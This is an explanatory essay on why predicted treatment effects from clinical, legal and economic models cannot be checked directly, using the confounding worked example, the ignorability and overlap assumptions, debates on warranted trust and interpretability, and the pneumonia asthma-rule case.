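# Human validation and trust in clinical, legal and economic models that predict treatment effects

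## What is a predicted treatment effect, and why can it not be checked against the truth?

A treatment effect is the difference between a person's outcome with an intervention and the same person's outcome without it. The intervention can be a drug, a court order or a place on a job programme, and the outcome can be survival, an appearance in court or a wage. Models predict these effects from medical records or case files so that a doctor, judge or caseworker can direct the intervention to the people it would help.

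Before proposing a training algorithm, Kim and Bastani (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models with Causal Guarantees*, made the usual argument that these models must be both causal and interpretable. They must be causal because they predict what would happen if somebody acted differently. They must be interpretable so that decision-makers can validate and trust the predictions. A person can read the whole rule of an interpretable model, such as a short decision tree. This matters partly because the data often give no way to validate the causal assumptions behind a predicted effect, and a reader who knows the field may spot where those assumptions fail.

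A predicted treatment effect can't be checked the way an ordinary forecast can, because the effect itself is never observed. A weather forecaster can take all the days in a year that were given a 70% chance of rain and count how many were wet.

### Potential outcomes

The standard notation comes from the potential outcomes framework, also named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Each person has recorded characteristics X, such as age, blood pressure or earlier convictions, and a treatment T, which equals 1 if the person gets the intervention and 0 if not. Each person also has two potential outcomes, Y₁ with treatment and Y₀ without it. The treatment effect is Y₁ − Y₀.

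A hospital's records contain Y₁ for the patients who took the drug and Y₀ for those who did not, but never both for the same patient. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) uses the established name for this, "the fundamental problem of causal inference", and compares it to missing data. Half of the outcomes are missing, and no later measurement can fill them in. The textbook's one exception is imaginary: identical twins, one treated and one not, would reveal an individual effect if only the treatment could make their outcomes differ.

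Models therefore aim at an average:

τ(x) = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | X = x]

Here E is the average over people whose recorded characteristics are x. This quantity is the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE. Kim and Bastani, like many others, call it the individual treatment effect, although it is an average over everyone with the same recorded characteristics. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators*, distinguish the CATE from the individual effect, Y₁ − Y₀. They use the CATE in its place because the effect for a particular person cannot be recovered without strong assumptions.

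An individual's treatment effect can differ widely from the CATE. Suppose that of 100 severely ill patients, 40 would die without a drug and 30 would die with it, so the CATE is −10 percentage points. The drug might save ten people and harm nobody, or it might save 25 and kill 15. The death rates are the same in both cases, so even a perfect experiment could not show which is true.

### Confounding: a worked example

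Average effects are easier to estimate than individual effects, but the estimates can still be badly wrong. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 patients, half have severe cases and half have mild ones. A drug lowers the death rate in both halves, and doctors give it mostly to the severe cases.

| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate without the drug | 40% | 6% | 23% |
| Death rate with the drug | 30% | 4% | 17% |
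| True effect, in points | −10 | −2 | −6 |
| Patients who get the drug | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Deaths among them | 240 | 8 | 248 (24.8%) |
| Patients who do not | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Deaths among them | 80 | 48 | 128 (12.8%) |

An analyst finds that 24.8% of treated patients died, compared with 12.8% of untreated patients. The drug appears to raise the risk of death by 12 percentage points, but it actually lowers it by 6. This distortion is called confounding, and it arises when something that affects the outcome (here severity) also affects who gets the treatment. Kim and Bastani's main warning about records of ordinary care describes the same pattern: sicker patients are more likely to receive drugs, so a naive model may make drugs appear not to work.

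Comparing treated and untreated patients of the same severity corrects the error. Among severe cases, 240 of 800 treated patients (30%) died, compared with 80 of 200 untreated patients (40%). Among mild cases, 4% of treated patients and 6% of untreated patients died. Severe and mild cases each make up half the population, so averaging the differences of −10 and −2 percentage points gives the true effect of −6 points.

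This correction is possible only if the hospital recorded severity. If it didn't, the analyst has only the two figures, 24.8% and 12.8%. A different hospital, where the drug really does kill 12 patients in 100 and doctors give it at random, would produce exactly the same figures.

### Ignorability and overlap

Two assumptions license the like-with-like comparison in general. Ignorability, which many authors call unconfoundedness, is the assumption that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to their potential outcomes:

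(Y₀, Y₁) ⊥ T | X

The sign ⊥ means "is independent of". Overlap is the assumption that every kind of person in the data had some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of going without:

0 < P(T = 1 | X = x) < 1, for every x

Together they turn the CATE into something that an analyst can compute from records, where Y is the outcome that actually occurred:

τ(x) = E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x]

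Under ignorability, the treated people with characteristics x are representative of everyone with those characteristics, so their average outcome estimates that group's average Y₁. The untreated people do the same for Y₀. Overlap ensures that the group contains both treated and untreated people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) also lists the condition that one person's treatment must not change another person's outcome. A job programme would violate this condition if its graduates took vacancies that other job-seekers would have filled.

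Ignorability can hold even when doctors' choices are unpredictable, as it does when a coin flip decides the treatment. It fails when the person choosing the treatment notices something that matters for the outcome but isn't recorded in the file. Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge's or caseworker's impression of somebody's demeanour.

Analysts can use data to test overlap by estimating the propensity score, P(T = 1 | X = x), and looking for people whose score is close to 0 or 1. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to drop the people who have no counterparts and estimate the effect among the rest. This estimate applies only to a narrower population, and it can differ a good deal from the effect in the full population, particularly where few people get the treatment.

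Data of this kind cannot test ignorability, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows. The assumption implies that, among people with the same characteristics, Y₁ has the same distribution in the treated and untreated groups, and so does Y₀. But Y₁ is observed only for the treated, and Y₀ only for the untreated. For the hospital that did not record severity, the assumption implies that 12.8% of the 1,000 treated patients would have died without the drug. The true figure is 33.2% (320 deaths among the 800 severe cases and 12 among the 200 mild ones), though it is not recorded anywhere. The textbook therefore refers to assessing the assumption, which is weaker than testing it. For instance, an analyst can calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the result.

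The two assumptions are also in tension. The more a hospital records about each patient, the more plausible ignorability becomes. But with enough detail, every patient is unique and has no match in the other treatment group.

### Effects and risks

Many of the models in use are risk models, which predict an outcome, such as death or failure to appear in court, rather than how an intervention would change it. Effect models predict the CATE. Kim and Bastani do not distinguish between the two. Of their three examples of predicting the effect of an intervention, only the efficacy of a drug for a given patient is an effect. The other two, the probability that a defendant is a flight risk and the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, are risks.

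To define a treatment effect, one has to name an intervention and an alternative. For a defendant, the effect could be the change in the probability of missing a court date if the judge orders supervision instead of release without conditions. For a borrower, it could be the change in the probability of repayment if the bank offers a longer term or, from the borrower's perspective, the change in next year's income if the bank grants the loan instead of refusing it.

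Sometimes a prediction of risk is enough to make a decision. Liu and colleagues retell a parable about deciding whether to take an umbrella. The umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, and everybody knows what it does in the rain, so a forecast is enough. Pretrial detention is somewhat similar. A defendant in jail cannot fail to appear, so the effect of detention on missed court dates is the negative of the risk under release (though detention has other effects, such as on jobs, that this risk leaves out). With supervision or a drug, however, nobody knows in advance how much of the risk the intervention removes, or for whom.

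Risk models trained on past records have a further weakness, because those records mix people who got the intervention with people who did not. In the example above, such a model would give a severe case a 32% risk of death. That figure is an average of the risk without the drug (40%) and the risk with it (30%), weighted by how often doctors prescribed it. If they had prescribed it less often, the figure would be higher, even with the same drug and disease.

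Whether a high risk goes with a large effect depends on the intervention. Prognostic factors change the outcome with or without the treatment, while effect modifiers change the size of the treatment effect. Severity in the example is a prognostic factor, and whether it is also an effect modifier depends on the scale. *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* (Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms by the odds ratio, which is the odds of death with the drug divided by the odds without it. That ratio is 0.64 for the severe cases and 0.65 for the mild ones, so by this definition severity is almost purely a prognostic factor. In percentage points, however, the drug lowers the risk of death five times as much in the severe cases. The CATE is a difference, so by that measure severity is also an effect modifier.

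Philipona and colleagues argue that in many clinical situations a patient's baseline risk, the risk without treatment, modifies the effect. They give the example of a drug that halves everybody's risk, which lowers a 2% risk by one percentage point and an 80% risk by forty. A doctor who gives such a drug to the patients at highest risk also treats those who gain most.

The people who seem to need an intervention most do not always benefit most from it. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed two randomized experiments with over 53,000 community college students in New York, some of whom received text and email reminders to renew their applications for federal financial aid. The reminders raised the share who filed by the deadline by 6.4 percentage points in 2017 and by 12.1 in 2018, from a base of just under 40%. Reserving the reminders for the students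 least likely to file would have done very poorly. The best policy put students with middling chances first and the least likely last. The researchers estimate that, in one of the two years, reminding half of the students in this order would have secured about 75% of the benefit of reminding all of them.

Public programmes show similar mismatches:

- In the United States, a scheme for unemployment claimants assigned compulsory job services according to how long each claimant would probably stay on benefits. Liu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which that prediction was in general unrelated to the effect of the services.
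- Cook County, Illinois, for a time used risk scores to recommend supervised release. In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision prevented somewhat more missed court dates among riskier defendants, but the size of the effect also differed substantially by race, so a single cut-off on risk did not pick out the people for whom supervision made the most difference.
- A programme to prevent hospital readmissions seemed to work less well as the predicted risk of readmission rose, according to *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (2020).

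Targeting by risk can still be reasonable. An agency may choose, as a matter of values, to serve the worst-off first even if they gain less. Risk is also much easier to estimate. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that real data sets can contain too little information to learn who benefits most. In its simulations of a more accurate effect model, targeting by effect gave better outcomes unless the policymaker had an extremely strong preference for helping high-risk people regardless of benefit.

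### Good predictions of outcomes, bad predictions of effects

One way to estimate the CATE without the missing outcomes is to build a model that predicts the observed ones, then run it twice for each person, once with the treatment switched on and once with it switched off. The difference between the two predictions is the estimate. However, high accuracy on observed outcomes guarantees little about the accuracy of this difference.

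Suppose one model predicts the true death rate for each of the four groups among the 2,000 patients. Another uses severity alone and ignores the drug, so it predicts 32% for every severe case, 5.6% for every mild one, and an effect of zero for everybody. The usual score for such predictions is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability of death and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for a survival). The first model scores 0.1344 and the second 0.1352. The scores differ by well under 1%, even though the second model gets every effect wrong, because severity explains most of the predictable variation in these deaths and the drug explains very little.

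*How to select predictive models for causal inference?* (Doutreligne and Varoquaux, 2023) simulates a treatment that reduces deaths among patients with many other illnesses but does little for healthier ones. Few of the very ill go untreated. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts deaths better than a simple linear model but estimates the treatment's effects worse. Its errors are concentrated among very ill patients who go untreated. There are so few of them that these errors barely change the overall score, but every predicted effect for a very ill patient depends on a guess about how such patients fare without treatment. The linear model does not match the true relationship, but it happens to extrapolate better. The journal version, *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* (2025), compared ways of choosing among models on a simulation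 and three health care data sets, and mean squared error, the standard criterion, did worst.

The score that one would want instead is the average squared error of the effects themselves:

E[(τ̂(X) − τ(X))²]

where τ̂ is the model's prediction. Computing it requires τ(X), the unknown that the model was supposed to supply. Researchers can calculate it in simulations, where they wrote the true effects themselves, and not in a hospital.

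*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes how deploying a model can make its predictions even harder to check. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, and the treatment would have helped, those patients do badly and the prediction looks right.

### What a randomized trial settles

A randomized trial removes confounding because chance, rather than a doctor, decides who gets the drug. Ignorability then holds by design, whether or not anyone recorded severity. If the 2,000 patients entered a trial, each arm would contain about 500 severe and 500 mild cases. About 170 patients would die with the drug and 230 without it, so the unadjusted difference in death rates between the arms would be −6 percentage points.

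The remaining difficulty is precision. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is about 1.8 points for that overall effect, which is small enough. For the 1,000 mild cases alone it is about 1.4 points, against a true effect of 2, so the trial could easily miss the benefit. A narrower group might be 100 severe cases in one age band who also have kidney disease. If the drug works for them as it does for other severe cases, the effect is 10 points and the standard error is 9.5. Halving a standard error takes four times as many patients.

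Real experiments have the same limit. The online tutorial *HTE I* uses a randomized survey in which some people were asked about spending on "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor". When the tutorial compares the effect of the wording between two broad political groups, the standard error of the difference is about 1 percentage point. When it compares single points on the scale of political views, the standard errors range from 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points. These comparisons divide people by only one characteristic, while a medical model may use dozens.

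Models that predict effects from clinical trials commonly use samples of 2,000 to 5,000 people, according to a review that Philipona and colleagues cite. At that size, a flexible model can easily mistake chance patterns for real differences between patients. Even with over 53,000 students, Athey and colleagues found their most flexible effect estimates noisy and doubted that the predicted sizes matched the real ones. Kim and Bastani therefore turn to observational data, the records of ordinary practice, which are far more plentiful. With observational data, however, ignorability must again be assumed. Trial data allow some checks on predictions for groups of people, but not for any one person.

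People therefore have to do much of the checking. Validation here means using expert judgement or data to check whether a model's predictions are correct enough for the decision at hand. When a model is a black box, meaning its rule is too large or complex to read, an expert may instead get a post hoc explanation, which is a summary, made after training, of what the model's predictions depend on. Experts also risk over-reliance, which means following a model's output when it is wrong. When the output is a predicted treatment effect, the outcome of an individual case rarely reveals the mistake. If a patient dies after taking a drug, the record looks the same whether the drug killed him or failed to save him.

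## Why should a person check the prediction before acting on it?

The four main arguments for having a person check a predicted treatment effect before acting on it concern hidden confounding, faulty or outdated data, facts missing from the case file, and the duty to justify a decision to the person it affects. Critics respond to each argument and object more generally that a model of proven reliability can be trusted without anyone understanding it.

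### Hidden confounding

No one can test ignorability from data alone, so anyone who relies on it needs knowledge from elsewhere. The people who treat patients or decide cases often have this knowledge, because their own choices cause the confounding. Hüyük, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Expertise* that doctors, because they are experts, choose treatments based on things that affect the outcome. Suppose a model trained without data on severity estimates that the drug in the earlier example causes 12 extra deaths per 100 patients. A doctor from that hospital could explain the figure at once, because she knows the drug went mostly to severe cases.

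The best reply is that she could have said so before anyone trained the model, and the analyst would then have collected data on severity. Hüyük and colleagues take this idea further and use knowledge of how experts choose to select the estimation method. They call it prognostic expertise when potential outcomes explain who gets the treatment, and they measure it as

1 − H(T | Y₀, Y₁) / H(T)

Here H(T) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the treatment decision, and H(T | Y₀, Y₁) is the uncertainty that would remain if both potential outcomes were known. The score is 1 if the potential outcomes fully explain the decisions and 0 if they explain nothing. The score for predictive expertise uses the treatment effect, Y₁ − Y₀, instead of the pair of outcomes. In the researchers' experiments, the type and amount of expertise strongly affected how well different estimation methods performed.

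This approach still assumes that the data contain every confounder. Doctors' expertise can also make treatment effects harder to estimate. If doctors decide from recorded characteristics alone, a high score on either measure implies poor overlap, because doctors who consistently pick the right patients leave few comparable patients untreated.

Expert knowledge is therefore most useful at the design stage. A later check might still catch a confounder that nobody thought of, if the predicted effect looks absurd. But confounding can also produce believable errors. Suppose the doctors had given the drug to 600 of the 1,000 severe cases and 400 of the 1,000 mild ones. Then 196 of the 1,000 treated patients would die, and so would 196 of the 1,000 untreated ones. The drug would seem to do nothing. Many drugs do nothing, so few readers would suspect that this one lowers the death rate by 6 percentage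 points.

### Faulty data and changed settings

Kim and Bastani want experts to be able to read models partly because defects in training data often cause preventable errors. The best-known example is a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk because asthma patients in the training data had received more intensive care. At the time, Kim and Bastani knew of no way to fix such causal errors other than having an expert correct the model by hand.

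A model can also fail when it is used in a new setting. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews the arguments in 34 publications. One of those publications describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training. When the model was used in a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting left many of the images ungradable.

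That example also supports the reply that monitoring may find such problems sooner than someone reading the model's rule would. Staff could see that the images were failing without knowing the rule, and someone who read it would have found no mention of the lighting. Blackman and Veerapen add that a clinician can compare a patient with the people in the training data even if the model is a black box.

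Monitoring is less helpful when the setting changes the treatment effect. Suppose a model predicts that 40% of severe cases will die without a drug and 30% with it, and a new hospital gives the drug to all its severe cases. If 40% die, the drug may not work there, or the patients may have been sicker to begin with. If 30% die, the prediction looks right, but the drug may still be useless and the patients may have been healthier to begin with. The hospital cannot tell which explanation is correct because it has no untreated severe cases for comparison. It would need to keep a comparison group or ask someone who knows how its patients and treatments differ from those in the training data.

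### Facts outside the file

A doctor may know that a patient is allergic to the drug, or a caseworker may know that a job-seeker is about to move away, but the model cannot use these facts if nobody entered them. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula might reliably predict that a man will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

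Meehl is better known, though, for his review of studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical rules, which found that the rules usually did at least as well. People who have extra information don't always use it well, and a person who overrides a model freely may see exceptions that aren't there.

This evidence applies only partly to treatment effects. Meehl's comparisons worked because researchers could later check which forecasts came true. Nobody can observe one person's treatment effect, so researchers can't score the model, or a doctor who overrides it, case by case. A fair test would randomly assign doctors either to follow the model or to be free to override it, then compare their patients' outcomes.

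A person who overrides the prediction also needs a fact that changes what the treatment would do, such as a patient's allergy to the drug. Frailty may raise a patient's risk of death with or without the drug, but that does not by itself show that the drug will help him less.

Unrecorded knowledge that might justify overriding the model in one case may also have distorted its predictions for everybody. If earlier doctors noticed frailty and acted on it but did not record it, frailty is a hidden confounder in the training data. Recording it would help with both problems.

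### Reasons owed to the person affected

Patients, defendants and benefit claimants can challenge a decision more easily if they know the reasons for it. A decision-maker who doesn't know what a prediction is based on may be unable to give them any reason beyond the prediction.

Opponents reply that informed consent has never required an explanation of how a treatment works, only of its risks and benefits. Blackman and Veerapen largely agree. They note that doctors already treat illnesses with no known cause, and cite estimates that up to two in three patients have a symptom that nobody explains to them in biomedical terms. In their view, the arguments from justice and fundamental rights rule out black boxes that make decisions alone, but not those that inform a clinician's decision.

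When a model predicts treatment effects, however, its prediction is the benefit that the patient has to weigh. If a doctor tells a patient that a drug will lower his risk of death by 10 percentage points, the patient's consent depends on that figure. He may not need to know the model's rule, but he does need to know whether the figure comes from a randomized trial or from ordinary records, and how uncertain it is.

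A person may also care about a different outcome from the one the model predicts. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) discuss the worry that a system could rank treatments by how much they extend life when a patient mainly wants to suffer less. They recommend that such systems offer a ranking of suitable treatments instead of a single one, and that patients also hear about the risks and side effects.

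*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify decisions they make with a black-box model. These explanations help show why the model made a prediction, but they don't settle whether the predicted benefit is real, because an explanation can accurately describe how a confounded model reached a wrong estimate.

### Is demonstrated reliability enough?

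Durán and Jongsma argue that people can be justified in trusting a medical algorithm without understanding how it works. Their position, computational reliabilism, holds that a person may believe a system's results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine a black box called "dose-AI" that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff would be justified in trusting a dose because the system is reliable, even though nobody could follow the calculation.

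They also doubt that explanations can provide this trust. An explanation of a black box usually comes from a second algorithm, and someone has to show that the second algorithm represents the first correctly. This is a good argument against relying on post hoc explanations alone, but it is weaker against a short decision tree that makes the predictions itself, because the reader sees the actual rule.

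The history of medicine gives the objection considerable support. Blackman and Veerapen quote authors who point out that doctors prescribe lithium and metformin without fully knowing how they work. Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Some authors therefore consider it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer interpretable models to more accurate ones.

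Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability against this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. One reply in Blackman and Veerapen's review is that accurate predictions don't automatically improve patients' health, because people respond differently to an algorithm than to their own judgement or a colleague's advice.

A more basic difficulty arises when the model predicts effects. Trials can show that a drug works even when nobody knows why, but a model trained on ordinary records has no such evidence behind it. The dose-AI example raises this problem, because the right dose is the one that would produce a better outcome than the alternatives. Durán and Jongsma list four indicators of reliability, and each is harder to apply to an effect:

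- **Verification and validation** compare a system's results with known solutions and experimental data. No real patient has a known treatment effect, so validation would require an experiment that compares doses.
- **Robustness analysis** examines whether a result depends on the details of the model. If the records omit severity, many different models can agree on the same confounded effect.
- **A history of successful use** shows that patients did well after following the recommendations. It does not show that they would have done worse on another dose.
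- **Expert knowledge** can help to assess whether the assumptions are plausible, but it brings back the human judgement that reliability was supposed to replace. Durán and Jongsma themselves consider it especially important in medicine.

The reliability objection is therefore strong when a randomized trial has tested the model, at least for patients and settings like those in the trial. Without a trial, somebody must judge whether ignorability is plausible. But that mainly requires knowing how people came to receive the treatment, which an expert can know without reading the model. So the objection is a better argument against requiring models to be interpretable than against requiring people to check them.

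A person who is justified in believing a prediction still has to decide what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction and put safety first. A good estimate of the effect of early antibiotics would help them, but they would still have to weigh the benefit against the side effects.

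### Warranted trust

Kim and Bastani want decision-makers to be able to "validate and trust" predictions, but more trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or an automated system, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. For example, a doctor can trust a model but not use it because she has no time.

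Too much trust and too little can both be costly. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits. Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust matches a system's abilities:

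- **Calibration** is the match between the level of trust and what the system can do.
- **Resolution** is how much trust changes when the system's abilities change.
- **Specificity** is how far trust attaches to particular parts or functions of the system instead of the whole. A doctor might trust a model's predictions for common conditions but not for rare ones.

These terms describe whether trust matches a system's abilities, but not why. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A system is trustworthy with respect to a particular "contract", meaning something it is supposed to do. If a doctor trusts a model because it has an attractive screen, her trust is unwarranted, even if the model happens to be good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*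 (2023) notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted. In this example, the doctor may by luck trust a good model exactly as much as she should.

Jacovi and colleagues propose a way to test whether people's trust in a model is warranted. Researchers measure the trust, make the model better or worse, and measure the trust again. If the trust is warranted, it should change when the model does.

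A doctor could easily fail this test with the two models of the 2,000 patients. If somebody secretly replaced the accurate model with the one that ignored the drug, a doctor who judged it by how well it predicted deaths would hardly notice. Her trust in the model might be warranted for predicting deaths but not for predicting what the drug does, because these are different contracts.

According to Jacovi and colleagues, warranted trust in a model can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the model reasons and finding that this matches one's expectations of good reasoning. A short decision tree may therefore not create intrinsic trust in a reader who doesn't know the field well enough to have such expectations. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour in an evaluation that a bad model could not pass. For treatment effects, a test of accuracy on observed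 outcomes doesn't meet this requirement, because a model can pass it and still predict the effects badly. A well-run trial comes much closer to meeting it.

They also count warranted distrust as a success. If an explanation leads a doctor to stop using a confounded model, she trusts it less but may make better decisions. A survey that only asks whether doctors trust a model more after seeing an explanation would record this as a failure.

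### Approving a model and checking a prediction

Checking can mean approving a model before anyone uses it, or examining each prediction before acting on it. These tasks require different knowledge. Hidden confounding and defective training data can affect many predictions at once, so reviewers should look for them before approval, when they have time to study how the data were produced and what evidence supports the predicted effects. A doctor who sees only one patient's prediction is unlikely to find such a problem. For example, a prediction that a drug will lower a patient's risk of death by 2 percentage points doesn't show whether the analyst accounted for how severe patients' illnesses were.

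The doctor can check for things the reviewers cannot know about a future patient, such as whether he has an unrecorded allergy or cares more about avoiding pain than about living longer. She can also check whether he resembles the people in the training data. She can do this without understanding the model's rule if the reviewers have told her what outcome the model predicts, which treatments it compares and for whom they approved it.

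Approval can also let other people benefit from an expert's work. Jacovi and colleagues describe expert opinion as one way for non-experts to gain extrinsic trust, and note that the expert can assess a model without being exposed to its decisions, much as a teacher evaluates students. But approval applies to a particular use, so the reviewers need to look again if the hospital starts treating different patients or changes the treatment that serves as the alternative, even if the model has not changed.

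## How is a readable model supposed to help a person find errors?

Kim and Bastani expect experts who read a model to notice its causal problems. Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation*, make a similar case: a reader can judge whether a model's conclusions make sense. For this to work, an expert has to do four things:

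1. See the relation. The model must contain it in a form she can read, and she must look at the right part of the model.
2. Compare it with what she knows. She needs an independent idea of the relation's direction and, to catch an error of degree, of its size.
3. Decide whether a mismatch is a discovery or a defect. For this she needs to know how the data arose, including who got the treatment and why.
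4. Have a defect corrected. Somebody must be able to change the faulty part without spoiling the rest, and must have a better value to put in its place.

Knowing what effect to expect is harder than knowing what risk to expect. Doctors can learn about risks by watching their patients, but their expectations about effects come from trials, biology or their own experience, which can be as confounded as the records. For example, a doctor who gives a drug mostly to severe cases will see many treated patients die, even if the drug helps.

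### The asthma rule

The standard example of a successful inspection is the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. It came from a mid-1990s Pittsburgh project that aimed to cut costs by identifying pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 hospital patients, about 11% of whom died. The records covered 46 characteristics, such as age, blood pressure and other illnesses.

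One of the methods produced if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), who developed this part of the project, give the example of a rule classing any patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 as high-risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the method also produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than patients in general.

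Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the researchers took this rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia patients but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals probably admitted most of the patients with asthma at once, some straight to intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing closely and seek help sooner. Early, aggressive care could have lowered their death rate below the average.

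The 2015 paper states the intensive-care explanation as fact, but in Caruana's later account the doctors call it likely. The difference matters because a patient sent home loses the benefit of intensive care but keeps some of the advantage of seeking help early, which is the other part of the explanation.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which are black boxes. On one data set, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which scores a patient by adding up weighted characteristics. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. They assumed that the networks had also picked up the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, but they worried that they couldn't tell what else needed fixing.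 For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive care, and a network would then recommend sending them home.

Logistic regression also gave asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see that weight and change it to zero or a positive number. The researchers went ahead with this kind of model.

Two decades later, Caruana and his co-authors returned to the 14,199 patients with a more flexible readable model, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions:

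log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one characteristic raises or lowers the score, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of characteristics. The model had 46 terms for single characteristics and 10 for pairs, and a reader could view each term as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.843 of logistic regression on the same patients.

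The graphs again showed lower risk for patients with asthma. They also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that the cause was again earlier and more aggressive care. The old rule-based system was readable, but it had not produced a rule about chest pain, so doctors had no such rule to question.

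### What the same error would do to a treatment decision

The pneumonia models predicted the risk of death among patients who received the usual hospital care, and for that purpose the asthma rule was correct. Caruana points out that an insurer could use it to forecast costs. Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed a problem. Caruana (2022) notes in a later talk that models score better on such a test when they include patterns like this one.

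The rule becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide whom to admit. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with hospital care and 20% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die with hospital care and 13% would die at home. A risk model trained on hospital patients ranks the asthma patients as the safest, so the hospital sends them home first and their death rate quadruples. Hospital care lowers the death rate by 15 percentage points for asthma patients and by 2 for everyone else, so asthma patients should have priority for admission.

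An effect model could in principle get this order right, but nobody could have trained one on those records, because every patient in them was in hospital and so overlap failed completely. Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home, though asthma patients are a likely exception. They thought it would be unethical to randomize patients between home and hospital, since some severely ill people would end up at home. They suggested instead randomizing doctors to work with or without the model and comparing how their patients fared.

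A later data set included patients treated at home, but the difficulty remained. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) tested a neural network on 686 patients. The network would have sent 394 of them home, and only five of those (1.3%) died or had another dire outcome, such as respiratory failure. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and the researchers had to assume that they would have done equally well at home.

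The same gap makes the asthma rule hard to correct. Setting the asthma term to zero would mean that asthma makes no difference, which the doctors did not believe. Making it positive requires a number, and the hospital records include no asthma patients treated at home who could be used to estimate it. According to Caruana, deleting asthma from the data before training doesn't solve the problem. Other characteristics, such as wheezing, partly identify the same patients, and their terms would probably pick up some of the same pattern. He recommends keeping the variable and editing the finished model.

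The pneumonia study shows that reading a risk model can expose a causal problem, at least when a relation in the model has the opposite sign from the one doctors expect. An error in a predicted treatment effect may be much harder to notice.

### Which faults leave a trace

Whether a reader can find a fault depends on how the fault changes the model. The table lists four common faults of effect models and a coding problem from the pneumonia data.

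| Fault | Can a reader see a trace? | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Poor overlap | Only if the model shows how many treated and untreated people each group contains | Counts and propensity scores |
| Variable measured after treatment | Often, because its name appears in the model | Times of measurement |
| Missing confounder | No, unless the predicted effect is implausible | People who know how patients came to get the treatment |
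| Badly measured outcome | Rarely | The outcome's definition and how staff recorded it |
| Missing values coded as normal | Sometimes, as an odd shape in a graph | The guide to the data |

Readers can't see poor overlap in a tree that prints only a predicted effect for each group. If nearly all asthma patients went to intensive care, a model of its effect would have to estimate from other people how asthma patients do without it, but the printed effect would look like any other. Ter-Minassian and her co-authors designed a tree that repeatedly splits the population on the characteristic that differs most between treated and untreated people. It then marks the groups where almost everyone or almost no one got the treatment and makes no estimate for them, so the reader can see whom the results leave out. The method still assumes that the data contain every confounder.

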